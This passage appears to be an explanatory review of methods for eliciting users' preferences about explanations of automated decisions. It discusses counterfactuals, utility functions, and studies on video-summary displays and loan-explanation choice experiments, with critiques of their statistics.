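# Eliciting End-User Preferences to Tailor Explanations of Automated Decisions: Methods and Pitfalls

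## Explanations, preferences and ways of asking

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes from data about a case, or recommends to a person who signs it off. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse loans, doctors use them to support a diagnosis, and employers use them to identify staff who may soon leave. Many of the systems are machine-learning models, which learn how to decide from past data, and the inner workings of the larger ones are too intricate for anyone to follow. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to make these models' outputs understandable.

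People want different things from an explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a bank's loan model with three audiences. A loan officer who has to check a recommendation may want to see similar past applicants. A refused applicant wants to know which factors to change, while an executive wants assurance that the model is reasonable in most cases. Two applicants can also differ, for instance in how much detail they are willing to read.

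An end user is a person who uses or is subject to an automated decision and did not build the system that makes it. Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people want, either by asking them or by observing their choices. Tailoring means changing the content or form of an explanation to suit one user or group.

### One refused loan, four explanations

Suppose a lender adds up risk points. An applicant gets 15 points for each payment missed in the past year, 3 for every tenth of the credit card limit in use, and 1 for every £1,000 requested. The lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or more. Ana has missed two payments, uses 80 per cent of her card limit and asks for £10,000. Her score is 30 + 24 + 10 = 64, so the lender refuses her.

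The lender could send Ana a feature importance explanation, which lists the inputs (features) that contributed most to the decision: "Missed payments, 30 points; card use, 24; loan size, 10."

It could also send an if-then rule, which gives conditions that are enough for the outcome: "If an applicant has missed two or more payments and uses at least 70 per cent of the card limit, we refuse the loan." Those two conditions add at least 51 points, so the rule holds for a loan of any size. Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, favour rules because each is a self-contained piece of knowledge and people can trace how an applicant's values lead to the result.

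A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Ana's could read, "If you had been using 30 per cent of your card limit instead of 80, we would have approved the loan." Her score would then have been 49. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form for automated decisions partly because a lender can give it without conveying the model's internal logic. A related form, the "even if" explanation, names a change that would not have changed the decision. Ana would have been refused even if she had asked for £1,000, with a score of 55. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, point out that such a statement suggests to the applicant that the size of the loan was not the main problem.

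Finally, the lender could explain the decision using concepts. A concept is a unit of meaning that a person can name, such as a place, an object or a colour in a picture. In Ana's case, one concept might be "trouble keeping up with existing debts", which covers her missed payments and card use and accounts for 54 of her 64 points. One concept can cover many patterns in the data. Arya and colleagues give the example of an employee who may leave because of "not being paid competitively", which looks different in the data depending on position, organisation and length of service.

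All four explanations are true of the same model and the same refusal. Each type also allows more than one explanation. A second counterfactual, with one missed payment instead of two, also gives 49 points. A second rule also covers Ana: two missed payments, at least 40 per cent of the card limit and a loan of at least £8,000. The order of importance can also change, depending on whom Ana is compared with. The figures of 30, 24 and 10 compare her with somebody who has no points. If she is compared with an approved applicant who missed one payment, uses 20 per cent of the limit and wants £9,000, the differences are 15, 18 and 1, which puts card use first.

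Real models are harder to explain because their inputs interact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit case. A short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. A standard method based on Shapley values splits the joint effect, assigning 2 to each of the interacting factors. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the card figure were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

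Faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the system did, rules out some explanations but still leaves many to choose from. "You asked for too much" would be a poor account of Ana's refusal, however readily she might accept it. Schneider and Handali (2019), in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*, give a visual example of the same danger. A model recognises a bird mainly by its body, but an explanation for a user who looks at heads highlights the head. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, call explaining a model after the fact underdetermined, since two methods can both be faithful and still give different answers.

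The law narrows the choice only a little. A US lender that refuses credit must disclose its principal reasons, which resembles a feature importance list. In its official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) announced that people whose credit is assessed automatically have a right to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, adds in a note on the court's judgment that the company need not disclose the whole algorithm and could instead indicate how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. That comes close to a counterfactual, though someone still has to choose which one to give.

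### Three things called a preference

The explanation a user "prefers" can mean at least three things. It can be the one the user likes, the one the user needs for a task, or the one that helps the user perform a task better, such as spotting a wrong output. Wachter and colleagues list three tasks for people subject to a decision, which are understanding it, contesting it, and working out what to change to get a better result next time. Schneider and Handali also separate a user's preferences from the purpose of the explanation, and acceptance of an explanation from its measured help with a task.

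Ana's case shows how the explanation a person prefers, the one she needs and the one that works best can differ. Suppose one of her two recorded missed payments is a clerical error. She likes the concept explanation best because it is short and sounds like something a person would say. To contest the refusal, she needs the data the lender held about her, which a feature list with the recorded values ("missed payments: 2") supplies. But she may skim past that figure, and the counterfactual "if you had missed one payment instead of two" might lead more people in her position to catch the error. Finding out which wording works best requires testing whether people catch such errors, because neither asking Ana which explanation she prefers nor reasoning about her task can show this.

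Participants in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) preferred forms of explanation with which they performed worse.

There are also two kinds of evidence for what someone wants, and neither establishes that an explanation helps them. A stated preference is what a person says they want or picks in a hypothetical choice, while a revealed preference is what their behaviour in actual use shows they want. Ana may tick "full details" in a survey but close the details page in the lender's app after two seconds every time. Her behaviour is real but ambiguous: the details may bore or upset her, or she may already have found what she was looking for. Stated preferences have other weaknesses. A person who has never thought about loan explanations may form a view only while answering (a constructed preference), and the questioning may alter the views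 it is meant to record (measurement reactivity).

### Scoring explanations with a utility function

To tailor an explanation automatically, a designer has to turn what users want into something a computer can calculate. The usual device is a utility function, a formula that scores each explanation for one user. Its most common form is additive, a weighted sum:

U(e) = w₁x₁(e) + w₂x₂(e) + … + wₙxₙ(e)

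Here e is an explanation, each x is a number that describes one of its features, such as length, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters to the user. The features describe the explanation, not the loan application.

Take three of them. Let x₁ be 1 if the explanation names a change the user could make, and 0 otherwise. Let x₂ be 1 if it lists every factor in the score, and 0 otherwise. Let x₃ be its length as a share of the longest message the lender allows, which counts against it and so carries a minus sign. Suppose that Ana's weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that the counterfactual about her card use has a length of 0.4, and that the feature list has a length of 0.8. Then:

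U(counterfactual) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.56

U(feature list) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22

The system would send Ana the counterfactual. For a loan officer with weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the same counterfactual scores 0.16 and the same feature list scores 0.62, so the system would send the feature list.

The direction of a preference is distinct from its weight. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning, illustrates this with medical explanations, where direction is whether a patient wants more or less technical jargon, and weight is how much the jargon matters to them compared with other qualities, such as empathy. Both direction and weight can change from one problem to the next, even for the same person.

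An additive formula also assumes that the value of one feature does not depend on the others, as Greco and colleagues state. This assumption is often doubtful. Ana might want either a change she can make or a full list of factors, but find the two together overwhelming. If both features have positive weights, the formula gives its highest score to a message that contains both, unless the extra length outweighs them. No choice of weights can represent a preference for "one or the other". A designer can add a term for the combination, but must then estimate another weight.

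Few people could say that actionability has a weight of 0.6 for them. Greco and colleagues argue that asking users for such numbers directly places too great a burden on them, and that it is better to have them judge whole examples and infer the weights from their answers. For instance, Ana's choice of the counterfactual over the feature list implies that w₁ + 0.4w₃ is greater than w₂. This excludes every set of weights that breaks the inequality, but many others remain, and further answers reduce their number. If Ana clicks on the wrong option, a method that treats every answer as certain will discard her true weights. The inferred weights also describe what Ana chooses, which may not be what helps her.

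### Ways of asking

Designers have borrowed most of their methods from marketing, psychology and decision analysis. The table sets out eight of them.

| Method | What the user does | What the designer obtains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Answers open questions, often about a sample explanation | Wishes, reasons and vocabulary, some of them unforeseen; no weights | Stated |
| Rating | Gives each explanation a score, for example out of five | A level of approval for each explanation, on a scale that people use differently | Stated |
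| Vote | Picks a favourite among finished explanations | A count of favourites across a group, without the reasons | Stated |
| Choice experiment | Chooses repeatedly between invented explanations that differ in several features at once | An estimated weight for each feature, usually for a group | Stated |
| Ranking | Puts a handful of explanations in order | Several inequalities at once, which limit the possible weights | Stated |
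| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two explanations, many times over | One inequality per answer, and weights that sharpen as answers accumulate | Stated |
| Running feedback | Comments on explanations, corrects them or skips them while using the system | Corrections and usage records with which to revise the next explanation | Stated and revealed |
| Inference from traits | Nothing new, or fills in a questionnaire about age, personality or expertise | A guess based on what similar people wanted | Indirect |

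Several of these methods overlap. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) treats picking a single favourite as a special case of ranking, one in which the respondent gives only the top place. A vote therefore doesn't record how the respondent would order the remaining options, or whether the runner-up was nearly as good. Choice experiments often consist of pairwise comparisons as well, and *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes the marketing version, choice-based conjoint analysis, this way. Choice experiments differ from the other methods in how the options are designed. If voters prefer a short counterfactual to a long feature list, the designer cannot tell whether they liked the brevity or the counterfactual. A choice experiment would also include long counterfactuals and short feature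 lists, so that the designer could separate the effect of length from that of explanation type.

The methods also differ in how much work they require. Comparing every pair among n explanations takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, so ten explanations require 45. The design of *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), a comparison of rating methods, illustrates this. Ranking the same ten gives the order within all 45 pairs in one exercise, but keeping ten explanations in mind is much harder than looking at two. Software can reduce the number of pairs by choosing each new question based on earlier answers.

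Inferring preferences from traits requires the least effort from the user. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, classes methods as active when they need explicit input from the user, such as written instructions or ratings, and as passive when the system infers preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological characteristics. Passive methods are useful for new users who have not yet answered any questions, but they predict what a type of person prefers, and an individual may not fit the type. Schneider and Handali add that saving the user effort can reduce privacy. It is fairly harmless for a lender to store Ana's preferred format, but not a measure of her intelligence collected to decide how complex her explanation should be.

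## Video summaries: interviews followed by a vote

Archivists and journalists who search large video collections often rely on short summaries, which software makes by selecting a few segments from the original. This automated selection can mislead. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Explanations for Video Summaries* (Inel, Tintarev and Aroyo, 2020) gives the example of a news broadcast warning of a powerful storm. The summary shows only the last area in the storm's path and one arbitrary day of its arrival. Viewers who watch only the summary cannot know what is missing. The researchers wanted to learn which display would best help these viewers judge how well a summary represents the full video. They interviewed a few professionals about what they wanted, built four displays and then had crowd workers vote on them.

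The displays compare the content of a summary with that of the original, but they do not explain why the software chose those segments. *An Experimental Study on Generating Plausible Textual Explanations for Video Summarization* (Eleftheriadis, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025) addresses that question by identifying the fragments of a video that most influenced the software and using an AI model to describe them in words. The study scores an explanation's plausibility by how closely its text matches a description of the summary, without asking any users. The more faithful of the two methods tested scored lower on plausibility when an explanation consisted of one fragment, but higher when it consisted of three. For an archivist deciding whether to watch the original, a comparison of content is arguably more useful than an explanation of the software's choices, though it would not help an engineer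 work out why the software keeps missing the main story.

### From five wishes to four dimensions

Inel and colleagues surveyed four media professionals, a group of media researchers, collection owners and archivists. The survey was qualitative, and the paper lists five preferences:

1. The summary should keep the scenes in their original order, because the order helps viewers follow the narrative.
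2. It should come with the audio track and a link to the original, and optionally with subtitles and a written summary.
3. The explanation should give an overview of the concepts that the summary covers and of those it leaves out.
4. The explanation should be a short text, to read after the summary or as subtitles.
5. It should appear in a box at the side while the summary plays.

From the wish to see what a summary covers and omits, the researchers derived four dimensions:

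- **Semantic coverage:** which concepts appear in the summary and in the original.
- **Semantic prominence:** how much weight each concept has in them.
- **Quantity coverage:** what fraction of the original's concepts the summary covers.
- **Distance:** how the summary differs from the original.

Semantic coverage follows almost directly from what the professionals asked for. The rest involves more interpretation. A person who wants to know what a summary leaves out may want a list of missing topics rather than a percentage, and the paper records no request for a percentage. Distance also overlaps with the other dimensions. If a summary covers 30 per cent of the concepts, it misses 70 per cent, so a chart of one figure also shows the other.

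The design departed most from the request for short texts. Inel and colleagues decided that sentences could not hold all the concepts in a video, so they used word clouds as a compromise between text and graphics. That may have been sensible, but they do not report checking with the four professionals afterwards whether word clouds were what they had in mind.

The more recent *VideoTrail* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that helps people find particular moments in YouTube videos. Before settling on a design, the team interviewed six people at Harvard University for 30 minutes each and had them try an early prototype on one familiar and one unfamiliar video. All six found its outline of the video useful, but four wanted to open the outline step by step instead of seeing all of it at once, and four wanted to choose which cues it showed. One of them thought keywords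 would be of little help for some videos but wanted even more text for a video essay, a specific wish that general questions might not have brought out.

Yeh and colleagues also report how many people raised each point, so a reader can trace a complaint through to a design goal. Inel and colleagues give no such counts, so any of their five preferences could come from one professional or all four. Even with counts, six people at one university cannot show how common a wish is. Yeh and colleagues based their goals on both the interviews and a theory of how people search for information.

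### Finding concepts and measuring their prominence

Inel and colleagues worked with 200 English-language news videos, each one to two minutes long. They generated two 10-second summaries and two 20-second summaries of each video.

To find the concepts, they used software to transcribe the speech and pick out the entities it mentioned, such as people and places. Another program labelled what was visible in each one-second frame. They then reduced the words to their dictionary forms, so that "storm" and "storms" would count as one concept. This produced an average of 36 entities and 175 labels per video, far too many for a word cloud, so they kept only the key concepts. From the speech, they kept people, places, organisations and events. From the images, they kept labels that appeared in the beginning, middle and end of the video, and more often than the median label. Each video had between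 4 and 73 key concepts left, with an average of 34.

The prominence of a concept is its frequency relative to the most frequent concept from the same source:

prominence = number of occurrences ÷ highest number of occurrences in that source

Suppose a newsreader says "Florida" four times and names nothing else more often. Florida then has a prominence of 1.0, and a governor named twice has 0.5. If the image label "sky" appears in 40 frames and the most frequent label appears in 80, "sky" also has a prominence of 0.5. If a concept occurs in both the speech and the image labels, the word cloud uses the value from the speech.

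This formula treats two spoken mentions and 40 seconds on screen as equal. Frequency is also only a rough guide to importance, since a newsreader may announce a resignation once and spend the rest of the report on background. The filter for image labels removes anything visible only at the end of a video, however striking. Inel and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The image software often returned the vague label "event", errors in the transcript could hide or distort entities, and people and machines may describe a video with different concepts. Every percentage in the displays is therefore a share of the concepts on the software's list, which may not match what a viewer considers the main points.

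### Four displays and a worked example

The researchers built four displays from these concepts.

| Display | What the user sees | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Summary WordCloud (the baseline) | The summary's concepts in green, with larger words for concepts more prominent in the summary | Semantic coverage, semantic prominence |
| Overlap Fraction | A ring chart with the percentage of the original's concepts that the summary covers in green and the rest in purple | Quantity coverage, distance |
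| Overlap WordCloud | The original's concepts, green if the summary covers them and purple if not, with larger words for concepts more prominent in the original | Semantic coverage, semantic prominence, distance |
| Combined WordCloud + Fraction | The Overlap WordCloud and the Overlap Fraction together | All four |

A storm report might have four key concepts: "hurricane" with a prominence of 1.0, "Florida" with 0.5, "Red Cross" with 0.4 and "governor" with 0.1. Summary A covers the hurricane and the governor, while Summary B covers the hurricane and Florida. The ring chart shows 50 per cent for both summaries, but the word clouds differ because "Florida" is a large purple word for Summary A and a green one for Summary B.

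The difference can also be put into a number. Weighted coverage, which is our own measure and not one that Inel and colleagues used, is the total prominence of the covered concepts divided by the total prominence of all concepts:

Summary A: (1.0 + 0.1) ÷ 2.0 = 1.1 ÷ 2.0 = 55 per cent

Summary B: (1.0 + 0.5) ÷ 2.0 = 1.5 ÷ 2.0 = 75 per cent

The two ways of counting can rank summaries in opposite orders. Summary C covers Florida, the Red Cross and the governor. The ring chart shows its coverage as 75 per cent, higher than that of A or B, but its weighted coverage is 50 per cent because it omits the hurricane.

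Weighted measures have a precedent in research on text summaries. *A Survey on Neural Network-Based Summarization Methods* (2018) describes the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau published in 2004. The Pyramid method also adds up the weights of the content units in a summary, but each unit's weight is the number of human-written summaries that include it. The method then divides the total by the highest total possible with the same number of units. If we applied this division to the storm report, B would score 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1 and A would score 1.1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.73.

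However, *QAPyramid* (2024), a later version of the method, points out that without a reference summary, people differ on which content is important. For example, an archivist who collects footage of the governor would rank Summary A above Summary B. Prominence based on frequency cannot represent that preference because it gives every user the same weights.

Word size is also an imperfect way to show prominence. Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, highlighted two words in a cloud and asked people which had the larger font. In an experiment with English words, people were right 99 per cent of the time at the smallest size difference tested when the larger word was also longer, but only 87 per cent when it was shorter. A long place name may therefore seem more prominent than a short one. The problem mainly affects words of similar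 font size, and people judged font size better than common opinion had led the researchers to expect.

### What the crowd workers chose

For the vote, Inel and colleagues recruited experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used 20 videos, each with one 10-second summary. Participants watched a full video and then its summary. They then looked at all four displays in random order and chose one or more that they found most useful for understanding how representative the summary was.

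The researchers selected five videos for each of four types, defined by whether many or few concepts were prominent and whether the summary covered many or few of the prominent ones. They then collected 400 judgments from 69 workers, 20 for each video and so 100 for each type.

| Prominent concepts in the video | Covered by the summary | Summary WordCloud | Overlap Fraction | Overlap WordCloud | Combined |
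|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | 22 | 18 | 27 | 46 |
| Many | Few | 15 | 22 | 31 | 49 |
| Few | Many | 29 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| Few | Few | 21 | 13 | 28 | 49 |
| **Total votes** | | **87** | **68** | **106** | **194** |

As the researchers expected, the combined display came first for every type of video. The results gave less support to their other expectations. They thought the Summary WordCloud would come last because it shows nothing about the original video, but the ring chart received fewer votes. That difference was not statistically significant.

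They also expected displays that show distance to be more useful than the baseline. The only support came from videos with many prominent concepts and a summary that covered few of them, where the Overlap WordCloud beat the Summary WordCloud by 31 votes to 15. This is plausible because such a summary leaves large purple words in the cloud. But where few concepts were prominent and the summary covered many, the ring chart, which also shows distance, got 15 votes to the baseline's 29.

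Finally, they expected the identity and prominence of the concepts to matter more than the fraction covered. The Overlap WordCloud did receive more votes than the ring chart for every video type, but within individual types the difference was significant only for videos with few prominent concepts and few covered.

Inel and colleagues conclude that people prefer the display with all four dimensions. The vote supports a weaker conclusion, partly because the combined display contained two of the other displays in full. A worker who cared only about the Overlap WordCloud gave up only some screen space by choosing the combination. The result may therefore reflect a liking for more information in general. A display pairing the ring chart with the Summary WordCloud, for instance, would have helped to separate the value of the chart from the value of seeing the missing concepts, but the study did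 not include one. Every cloud also drew on the full list of key concepts, so the vote does not show how many concepts people want. And despite the advantage of containing two other displays, the combined display was not chosen in 206 of the 400 judgments.

The judgments were not independent either. Seven workers each judged all 20 videos, contributing 140 judgments, or 35 per cent of the total. The combined display led the runner-up by 88 votes, so the tastes of these seven people could in principle account for the whole lead.

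The researchers used Cochran's Q, which tests whether respondents choose several options equally often. With two options, Q is the squared difference in votes divided by the number of judgments that include exactly one of them. For the Summary WordCloud and the ring chart, the squared difference is 19² = 361 and the published Q is 2.39, which implies about 151 such judgments. Since there were only 69 workers, the test must have counted several judgments by the same person as separate cases, which can make a result look more certain than it is. The paper also reports about 20 comparisons without mentioning a correction for their number, which makes the findings for single types of video particularly shaky.

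It also matters that crowd workers chose the display, although media professionals had stated the needs. The workers knew only that the aim was to help video archives. They had also just watched the full video, so they could check the cloud against memory. An archivist would use the display to avoid watching the video, so they would have to trust the cloud and might care more about where in the video a missing topic occurs. Some workers did suggest showing this, and others wanted to see each topic's share of the original and of the summary, but neither idea was an option in the vote.

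Although the paper's title mentions personalised explanations, the vote also provides little evidence about tailoring to individuals, because it produced one winner for everyone. The answers of the seven workers who judged all 20 videos would be better evidence. They would show whether each person had a stable favourite or changed it with the video, but the paper does not report this.

### When the display supplies the standard

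In a second study, Inel and colleagues looked at how people use the winning display. They kept 18 of the videos and showed workers two 10-second summaries of each, with the combined display under both. They told the workers to use the displays to decide which summary was more representative, and to explain their decision. The study gathered 360 judgments from 76 workers, who considered the two summaries equally representative in 126 judgments, favoured one in 97 and the other in 91, and rejected both in 46.

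The researchers concluded from the written comments that people used all four dimensions. Workers who rejected both summaries typically complained that the main topics were missing. Others based their decision on the displayed percentage. One preferred a summary that "covers 10% more of the video concepts", and another mentioned a lead of 6 per cent. A third noticed that "the emphasis is different" but pointed out that the percentages were the same. Anyone who compared only the percentages for the storm report would call Summaries A and B equal, even though A leaves out Florida. Some workers considered more than the percentage. One of them saw equal percentages but preferred the summary that better conveyed the importance of the concepts in the cloud.

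These comments are weak evidence that people need a percentage. Every participant saw one and was told to use the display, so the study cannot show whether anyone would have judged a summary by its share of concepts without it. The workers may have taken this criterion from the display, which would make it a constructed preference, one they formed while doing the task. The ring chart had received the fewest votes in the first study, yet some people relied on its percentage once they saw it.

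Experiments on other decisions make this explanation more credible. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked 2,000 people whether they would promote an employee who was more likely to advance through the ranks or one who was more likely to stay with the company. When both chances appeared as numbers, 28 per cent chose the employee more likely to advance, and when both appeared in words, 33 per cent did. The share rose to 44 per cent when only the chance of advancement was a number, and fell to 22 per cent when only the chance of staying was. A key matched each verbal description to its number, so participants had the same information in all four conditions. The researchers found similar shifts when they compared numbers with bar graphs, including in a task where participants earned money for hiring the right person.

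The combined display has a similar imbalance, because it gives the fraction of concepts as a number but shows their prominence only through word size. Chang and colleagues did not study word clouds or video summaries, so their results do not prove the same thing happened here. A direct test could randomly assign people to see the word cloud alone, the ordinary percentage, the weighted percentage or no display. If people rated Summaries A and B as equal with the ordinary percentage but preferred B with the weighted one, the choice of number would be affecting their judgement.

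Neither study measured whether the workers' judgments were accurate. The researchers had no independent measure of which summary was more representative, so they could not tell whether a display led people to choose it.

Later work offers two possible measures. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ViSIL*, had people view a summary or a full video once and then answer multiple-choice questions about the video. People answered more accurately when the summaries included more images. With three images and a text, they came close to the accuracy of people who had seen the full video, and their average response time was 66 seconds instead of 85. Li and colleagues also developed a score for the information that a summary loses:

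information loss = log [P(C | V) ÷ P(C | S)]

Here C is a detailed written description of the video, V is the video and S is the summary. P(C | V) is the probability that an AI model assigns to the description after processing the video, and P(C | S) is the probability it assigns after processing only the summary. If the two probabilities are equal, the loss is zero. If the description is four times as probable given the video as given the summary, the loss is log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. In the researchers' tests, both people and AI models tended to give more correct answers when the summaries had lower losses.

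Researchers could use question answering to test the displays. They would first find pairs of summaries in which one leads to a clearly higher number of correct answers than the other. They would then show each pair to groups of archivists who had not seen the original video, using a different display for each group, and count how often each group picked the more informative summary.

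## Loans and advertisements: choice experiments

The vote on video summaries could not show which part of the winning display people valued. With a choice experiment, an analyst can estimate how much people value each feature, because the options combine the features in different ways. In choice-based conjoint analysis, the marketing version, the options are invented products. Health economists use such experiments to learn which treatments patients want, and political scientists use them to study opinions on candidates and immigration. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), many human-computer interaction research groups do not yet use the method by default.

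Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, treated explanations as the products in a choice experiment. They studied explanations of automated decisions about which advertisement to show someone online and whether to grant a loan.

### Separating three features

The explanations varied in three attributes:

- **Format:** a counterfactual or an importance ranking. A one-sided ranking lists only the inputs that counted towards the decision, while a two-sided ranking also lists those that counted against it.
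- **Complexity:** three inputs or six.
- **Specificity:** individual items, such as "basketballnews.com", or broader categories, such as "sports websites".

Every question offered a choice between a counterfactual and a ranking. The two also differed in length, with one naming three inputs and the other six, and in whether they were specific or general. A single answer therefore cannot show why someone made a choice. But the combinations changed from question to question, so a respondent who picks the counterfactual both when it is short and specific and when it is long and general probably cares about the format.

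The analysis uses an additive utility function, with one weight (a "part-worth") for each level of each attribute. A logit formula turns the utilities of explanations A and B into the probability that a person chooses A:

P(A) = e^(U(A) − U(B)) ÷ (1 + e^(U(A) − U(B)))

If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and it rises towards 100 per cent as A's advantage grows. A wrong click therefore shifts the estimates a little but does not rule out a person's true weights.

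Suppose that the weights of Ana, the refused loan applicant, are 0.3 for a counterfactual, −0.1 for a one-sided ranking and −0.2 for a two-sided one. Six inputs get 0.2 and three get −0.2, while specific inputs get 0.4 and general ones −0.4. The weights within each attribute add up to zero. Option A is a counterfactual with three specific inputs, and option B is a one-sided ranking with six general ones:

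U(A) = 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.5

U(B) = −0.1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.3

P(A) = e^0.8 ÷ (1 + e^0.8) = 2.23 ÷ 3.23 = 0.69

Ana would choose the counterfactual 69 per cent of the time. If the counterfactual were general and the ranking specific, the probability would fall to 31 per cent, even though she prefers counterfactuals when everything else is equal.

Respondents answered only six questions about each kind of decision, too few to estimate one person's weights reliably. Ramon and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical Bayes model, which assumes that individual weights vary around a population average and relies heavily on everyone else's answers to estimate each person's weights. This method describes a group well, but six answers would be a weak basis for tailoring explanations to Ana.

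### What people chose

In the first study, 216 people answered questions about both advertisements and refused loans. In the second, 960 people each considered one of four situations, in which a lender had accepted or refused someone's application for a laptop loan or a mortgage. The table gives the average weights. The weights for three and six inputs are equal in size but opposite in sign, as are those for general and specific inputs.

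| Decision | Counterfactual | One-sided ranking | Two-sided ranking | Six inputs | Specific inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | −0.44 | 0.77 | −0.33 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| Refused loan (first study) | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Accepted laptop loan | −0.92 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Accepted mortgage | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Refused laptop loan | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
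| Refused mortgage | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Counterfactuals were unpopular after an acceptance. The logit formula implies that a person with average weights would choose a two-sided ranking over an otherwise identical counterfactual 83 per cent of the time for an accepted mortgage, and about 50 per cent of the time for a refused one. The formats did not differ significantly in any of the three refusal conditions. The estimates show only that refusals removed the dislike of counterfactuals. They do not show that people then preferred them, which readers could infer from the abstract's description of counterfactuals as unpopular "unless they follow a negative outcome".

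In the second study, people who answered questions about refused loans gave specific inputs at least as much weight as people who read about accepted loans did. They were therefore not answering at random, which would also have pushed the format weights towards zero.

Ramon and colleagues had predicted this pattern. People tend to look for what did happen rather than what did not, so a counterfactual is usually an awkward answer to "why?" After a refusal, however, it describes how to get a good outcome. The researchers acknowledge that the two formats also looked different, and that the counterfactuals involved double negatives while the rankings showed numerical weights. Some respondents may therefore have disliked the wording of the counterfactuals rather than the idea.

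People preferred six inputs to three in every situation except the refused laptop loan, where the difference was not significant. This contradicts the common assumption that the shortest explanation is best, but the study tested only two lengths, so we can't tell where the benefit of adding inputs ends. The model gives length the same weight in every format, which is doubtful because a longer ranking provides more reasons, whereas a longer counterfactual requires more changes. In Ana's case, changing her card use alone would have been enough, so most of the changes in a six-change counterfactual would be unnecessary.

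People preferred specific inputs for loans and general ones for advertisements. The researchers had also predicted this, based on the theory that people think about a purchase abstractly at first and concretely later. People usually see an advertisement before deciding to buy, and receive a loan decision after applying. In the second study, people preferred specific inputs whether the loan was large or small, accepted or refused, which makes it less likely that the loan's size or outcome explains the preference. But advertisements and loans differ in many other ways. A list of visited websites may remind people that a company is tracking them, while a loan applicant may want exact figures to check for errors.

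### Counterfactuals against other rivals

How useful people find counterfactuals also depends on the alternatives. *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes* (Kenny and Huang, 2023) compared them with semi-factuals, or "even if" explanations. Fifteen people rated the usefulness of both types from 1 to 5 for three accepted loans and three refused ones. For refused loans, counterfactuals scored 4.53 and semi-factuals 2.60. For accepted loans, counterfactuals scored 2.33 and semi-factuals 3.60. An accepted applicant can benefit from learning that she could have borrowed more, but a refused applicant who learns that a smaller request would also have failed still does not know what to change.

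Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, offered a wider choice by asking each of 698 participants to read about one of six situations and rank six explanations. Overall, participants ranked a complete account of all the causes highest. For a refused loan, however, the most popular explanations were the counterfactual and a comparison with a successful applicant. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the driver's usual journey was about as popular as the complete account. All three research groups thus found that counterfactuals do relatively well after a refused loan. People preferred them to semi-factuals and complete accounts, but not clearly to importance rankings.

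Aryal and Keane tried to make semi-factuals more informative by adding a reason. Their software gradually increases one input, such as the size of the loan, and leaves the others unchanged. At each step, it measures how much every input contributes to the decision. As the loan grows, its size does less to support approval, and the software looks for the input whose contribution rises most to compensate. An applicant who received $20,000 might read that he would have been accepted even if he had asked for $65,000, because he has a fair credit score.

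In a test of the idea, 15 people saw 32 loan scenarios, half of them refusals, and chose which of two semi-factuals would be more useful to the customer. They preferred the version with a reason to the one without in 69 per cent of cases for accepted loans and 80 per cent for refused ones. The reason may matter more after a refusal because a statement with no reason rules out one remedy without suggesting another.

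The longer version contained everything in the shorter one, though, a weakness shared by the vote on video displays. A conjoint design could have compared the reason with other additions of equal length and included counterfactuals, which this study did not offer. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, also overstates the strength of the evidence. A 69 per cent majority among 15 independent answers could not produce a value that low, so the test must have treated the 240 choices for each outcome as independent, although each person made 16 of them.

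In a second experiment, another 15 people compared bare semi-factuals that the software had scored as good or bad. The good ones changed the input more, and people chose them in 69 per cent of cases for accepted loans and 81 per cent for refused ones. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense the influence of an unmentioned factor. A simpler possibility is that larger changes are more informative. "You could have borrowed $65,000" is better news than "you could have borrowed $25,000", and being refused even a tiny loan shows more clearly that the amount was not the problem.

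### Imagined applicants and untested understanding

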